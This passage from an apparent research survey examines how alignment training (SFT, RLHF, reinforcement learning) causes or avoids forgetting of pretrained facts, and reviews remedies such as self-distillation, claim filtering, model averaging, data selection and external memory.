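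s = (h − f) / (t − f)

Suppose 76% of the missing facts pass, along with 90% of the facts the model still gives. If 20% of the invented facts also pass, about 80% of the missing facts are still stored. If 70% pass, the estimate falls to 30%. The 76% is therefore hard to interpret without the invented facts as a control.

This formula's estimate is probably too low, because a fact that has become hard to reach may also be harder for a probe to detect. Researchers should therefore report each test's result separately.

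#### Controls for new learning

For the retraining test, researchers should train copies of the model on half of the facts and test them on the other half, using several formats. They should do the same with the invented facts. If scores rise equally on the real and invented facts, the model has learned to guess better and has not recovered anything.

Researchers could also teach the missing facts to a copy of the aligned model and measure how quickly it learns them. If it learns them no faster than invented facts, that is evidence that the missing facts were erased, although in the grammar experiment relearning slowed down before the stored representations changed.

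Finally, the researchers would train another copy of the base model on ordinary text for the same number of steps, to separate the effects of alignment from those of further training. Facts that both this copy and the aligned model lose may have nothing to do with alignment.

#### What the results would mean

| Pattern for a fact the base model gives | Most likely meaning | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
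| The aligned model gives it when asked normally | Accessible | A lucky guess |
| A new prompt brings it out | Stored, but hard to reach from the first prompt | The prompt gives the answer away |
| The model refuses, then answers once the refusal direction is removed | Withheld | Removing the direction also makes the model guess more |
| Prompts fail, but the first token or a list of options works | Probably stored, but unable to compete with other answers | Partial knowledge is enough to choose or complete the answer |
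| Only a probe finds it | Some trace remains, perhaps too little to produce the answer | The probe detects plausible answers |
| Retraining on other facts restores it, but does not help with invented facts | Stored, but the tested prompts could not reach it | The retraining data contain the answer |
| Retraining helps equally with invented facts | No evidence of storage | Stored facts may be mixed in with the guesses |
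| Only undoing part of the weight change restores it | Unresolved | The correction puts the fact back |
| Every test fails, and relearning is as slow as for an invented fact | Probably erased | All the tests share a blind spot |

These patterns are more reliable for groups of facts than for a single one, because luck can explain one success but not hundreds.

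## Which training choices preserve or widen access to knowledge?

A model usually keeps more of its old abilities when it learns from its own correct answers, as in reinforcement learning, than when it copies answers from another source. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also bring out facts that aligned models rarely gave. Developers can also limit the damage from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but most of the remedies have drawbacks, such as more refusals or the need to run a second model.

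### Learning from the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with dozens of settings. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

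Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and barely changed scores on older tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matched that improvement only with large drops on other tasks, and in mathematics even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop.

To find out what predicts the loss, the researchers used a small image network that could recognise clothing and tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. For a picture of a 3, any odd digit counted as correct, so many different patterns of answers were fully correct.

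The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' answers on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Suppose a model asked for a Manchester band gives these invented probabilities. Blur, a London band, is the wrong answer.

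| | Oasis | The Smiths | Blur | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| After learning from its own correct answers | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.51 |
| After copying examples that always say "The Smiths" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.61 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved three times as far. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the smallest KL divergence of any distribution that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the closest solution the model can represent. They call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor".

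The proof does not cover RLHF, where one correct answer can earn a higher reward than another. Graded rewards can push a model well past the nearest correct solution, as in the earlier example where The Hollies almost vanished. The proof also uses KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the original model, while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π). This difference matters less because KL(π ‖ π₀) still explained 93% of the variation in the image network.

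Two further experiments suggest that the answers a model learns from matter more than the algorithm. When the researchers used SFT to train the image network on the correct labels closest to its original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, a method that trained the model only on its own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad responses, behaved like SFT.

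The samples may also need to be fresh. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), SFT on the model's own earlier responses still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. SFT typically needed a high learning rate to do well on the new task, and that rate often caused severe forgetting.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. They argue that reinforcement learning looked safer in earlier studies because those studies used old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining.

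They also dispute that KL divergence on the *new* task is the right thing to measure. They prove a limit on the loss that depends on the *old* task:

|change in average reward on the old task| ≤ B √( H D / 2 )

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. If responses have at most 100 tokens and D is 0.0002, reward on the old task can fall by at most 10% of the range. A low divergence on new prompts doesn't guarantee this unless the old prompts are similar. InstructGPT's KL penalty had the same weakness, since it covered only customers' instructions.

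The two studies measured different kinds of forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues tracked skills their model had learned a few steps earlier in the sequence, while Shenfeld and colleagues tracked abilities their model had before the experiment began. Recently learned skills may be easier to disrupt. Knowledge from pretraining is closer to the abilities Shenfeld and colleagues tracked, although neither study tested rare facts separately.

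How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on where the examples come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B on examples generated by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on a much wider range of tests, probably because Qwen3-14B's writing was already similar to that of Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen model trained with SFT scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

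*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a difference in style alone can cause errors in a simple classifier with several ways to express each answer. For example, a teacher might always be correct but write "Yes" every time for one answer and alternate between "No" and "Not really" for the other. SFT raises the score of "Yes" on prompts that resemble the new task's average prompt, because no single negative wording gets as much reinforcement. "Yes" can then win on prompts where the answer is no. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the classifier because it rewards every correct wording equally. Real networks are far more complex, but the example responses used to train assistants often share a strong house style.

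In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's existing circuits than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did when the model learned to answer science questions, but SFT learned the task faster.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

SFT examples can also contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reproduces a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that learning such facts makes a model get familiar ones wrong.

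The researchers asked a model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then trained on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested known facts that were not in the training data.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on those other facts reached 93% within the first two passes through the data, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the data contained no unknown facts, so the drop in this experiment came from learning new facts rather than from learning to answer questions.

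#### Which old facts suffer

To find out why, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning 10,000 realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while learning 10,000 identifiers lowered it by 2.1. With a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for names and by no more than 4 for identifiers. The model learned the same number of facts in both cases, so a shortage of storage space can't explain the difference.

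Their explanation uses an associative memory like the one Palit and colleagues studied. Each subject has a key k, and an update on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old fact by

η × (how far the update pushes towards y) × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are similar. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when these pushes add up to more than the lead that "Italy" had over other countries. It should forget facts with a narrow lead first. These are probably often rare facts, which the experiment mostly excluded by testing only facts that the model always got right.

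The theory does not fit all the results. It predicts that the damage grows with the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the old ones. The average similarity was 0.45 for identifiers, so a million of them should have done more damage than 10,000 names, but they did less. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all text and does no harm. The researchers present the theory as qualitative, and it correctly ranks four kinds of name when the number of facts is the same.

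#### Two ways to protect old facts

One remedy is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers. The other is *self-distillation*. After one pass through the known facts, the researchers saved a copy of the model, then added a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ KL( saved copy ‖ current model )

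| Training on known and unknown facts | New facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT | about 91% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which may suit developers who only want to change its behaviour. Self-distillation lets the model keep old facts and learn new ones, but training has to compare the model with a saved copy of itself throughout. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the outputs helped much less.

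The researchers also tried both remedies on ordinary instruction tuning, using 15,000 examples from a dataset called Alpaca:

| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Responses a judge model preferred | Known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| SFT on attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The study measured facts directly before and after instruction tuning, and ordinary SFT lowered the score by a net of only 2.6 points. Both remedies produced a net gain instead, probably because the model learned how to answer short questions without losing many facts. The comparison is slightly uneven because the preference scores come from the fourth pass through the data and the fact scores from the end of training. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may still store some of the lost facts.

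### Removing unfamiliar claims from the examples

Developers could instead rewrite the examples so that they contain only what the model knows. *Stick to What You Know* tests this method, called Recall Rewrite, on about 3,500 conversations used to fine-tune Qwen3-4B. A stronger model splits each example response into claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. The stronger model then removes any claim the base model cannot recall consistently, and replaces the response with a refusal if too little remains.

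UNIT-cut, a method that requires fewer resources, removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The table shows the results when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Training examples | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
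| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed far more false claims than true ones, but it also halved the correct information users received. Most of its refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model made many mistakes. UNIT-cut prevented fewer errors but lost almost no correct claims, so it is the better of the two for breadth. In a separate test, Recall Rewrite also refused 30 of 541 instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, where missing facts are rarely a reason to refuse.

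The researchers then varied the proportion of known claims while keeping the number of refusals in the training data fixed. The model refused 214 biographies when trained on only known claims, but 13 when trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims. Training only on familiar facts therefore seems to teach a model to stop answering when it reaches the limit of its knowledge, though it sometimes stops too early.

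### Can reinforcement learning improve recall?

Yang and colleagues took three instruction-tuned models and rewarded them for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning first. They removed any test question that asked about a fact in the training data, so the models couldn't pass by memorising answers during the experiment. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
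|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was about 27%. Leaving out SimpleQA raises it to about 36%.

Learning the test format explains little of the gain on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. SFT on the same material would also have taught the format, but it changed accuracy by less than three points. But on PopQA, SFT did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models helped only slightly.

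#### Where the extra answers came from

Before training, the team sampled 128 answers to each question. They then looked at the questions where the original model's most probable answer was wrong. When the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, training corrected about 52% of these errors on Natural Questions. When it never appeared, training still corrected 6% to 13%.

With more sampling, the model could still have produced many of the answers missing from all 128 samples. The study does not separate recovered facts from improved guesses, and a model might learn to guess better from the other questions. The 6% to 13% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of these facts that training recovered.

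The pass@k results support the same conclusion. After training, the model found as many correct answers in one or two samples as it had in 16 or 32 before. At 256 samples, the gap between the model before and after training was substantially smaller. Training mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, which would help an ordinary user who asks only once.

The failure on SimpleQA fits this account. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every answer in the group is wrong, as often happens if the model rarely produces the right one, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

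Hard questions were the most useful for training, as long as sampling eventually produced some correct answers. Questions that the model had not answered correctly in any of 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data. Training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for the same number of easy questions. Repeated sampling occasionally found a correct answer, and the reward then made that answer more common.

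All three models had already been aligned, and the study did not test their base versions. The gains show that aligned models store facts they seldom give, but not that alignment is the reason they seldom give them. To test that, researchers could identify facts that only the base model gives, train the aligned model on other questions, and check whether it then gives those facts more often than facts neither version gave before.

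#### A cost of rewarding only the final answer

Models that reason before answering can learn false claims when training rewards only the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on knowledge questions and looked for false statements in reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Training reinforced those statements along with the correct answers.

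The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and tested the model at later stages of training. On average, the model became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose false statements that had been rewarded, compared with 0.17 points for unrewarded ones. Retracting the statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference. Multiple-choice questions do not show how often the model would state the error unprompted, but the model also became more likely to write it.

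Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models answer without reasoning. But reasoning helps models recall what they know, so developers who want to keep that benefit while avoiding the problem may also need to reward the accuracy of the reasoning.

### Does training for reasoning narrow what a model can solve?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found less encouraging pass@k results for mathematics and code. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that training made some existing solutions more likely but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all.

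An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Its trained version always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves 5 on average. With 18 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more than the trained model on average, and with 256 it solves practically all 100.

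Wen and colleagues replied that a base model given hundreds of attempts often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer on more varied tasks, and their model solved some problems that its starting model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always cause narrowing, though it can in short or poorly designed runs.

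The losses that Yue and colleagues saw are compatible with RL's Razor, because its proof assumes that training uses exact probabilities. Real training uses a limited number of samples, so the model can lose rare correct solutions, as in the example of The Hollies.

Wen and colleagues' objection is harder to address for factual recall, because a one-word answer includes no reasoning to check. Invented facts would have to serve as the control instead.

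### Averaging, data selection and external memory

Three other remedies make it possible to keep SFT or preference training while reducing its side effects.

*Model averaging* blends the weights from before and after alignment:

θ = (1 − a) θ_before + a θ_after

One remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, where *a* is the share given to the post-RLHF weights. A smaller *a* keeps the model closer to the original. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many remedies and found this averaging particularly effective. Using a different *a* for different layers further improved the trade-off between alignment and retained abilities.

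*Data selection* leaves out the preference pairs most likely to cause damage. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALIGN, a method used to choose 5% of a large preference dataset for DPO. It favours pairs in which the two responses are similar in length and the starting model doesn't strongly prefer either. A pair teaches the model little if it already strongly prefers the better response, and reversing a strong preference for the worse one takes a large change to the model.

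*External memory* leaves the original weights alone. In *MemSFT*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 8B model on biology, earth science or law. At each token, a small network called a router decides how much weight λ to give its predictions:

p = (1 − λ) p_original + λ p_memory

The table compares the measured benefits. General ability is the average of five tests in each study, but the tests differ.

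| Remedy | Change in general ability | Change without the remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | Better trade-off in OpenLLaMA 3B and Mistral 7B | Larger loss for the same alignment | Gives up some of the alignment |
| BALIGN, Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness data | −0.9 points | −5.4 points | Scoring every pair and tuning the selection |
| MemSFT, Qwen3-14B, biology | +0.4 points | −31.4 points | Running a second model for every token |
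| MemSFT, Qwen3-14B, law | +0.6 points | −10.3 points | Running a second model for every token |

Averaging is the simplest method because it needs no extra training, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. When Wang and colleagues tried averaging on their biology task, no blend matched the external memory on both biology and general ability. Like any method that undoes part of the weight change, averaging may restore a fact that alignment had erased, which isn't a drawback for a user who wants that fact.

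Most of BALIGN's protection seems to come from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs reduced Llama's loss from 5.4 points to 1.1, almost as much as careful selection did. Selection made a bigger difference to alignment. The share of test pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher probability rose by 10.8 points with BALIGN, 7.0 with the random sample and 8.7 with the full dataset. Kim and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so these figures cover only an extra round of preference training.

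MemSFT prevented the largest losses, but those losses came from narrow specialist training. Much of the biology data consisted of DNA, RNA and protein sequences, which are very unlike ordinary text and would not be used to align an assistant. MemSFT can reduce the computation needed for training because several models can share one memory. Adapting four Qwen3 models took an estimated 22% of the computation that full SFT would have needed. But the models must use the same tokens, and each response requires running the memory as well as the original model.

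Freezing a model's weights also does not guarantee access to the knowledge stored in them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the router with a fixed λ of 0.7, Qwen3-14B's general score fell from 83.2 to 44.3, even though its own weights had not changed. The memory's predictions outweighed the model's own.
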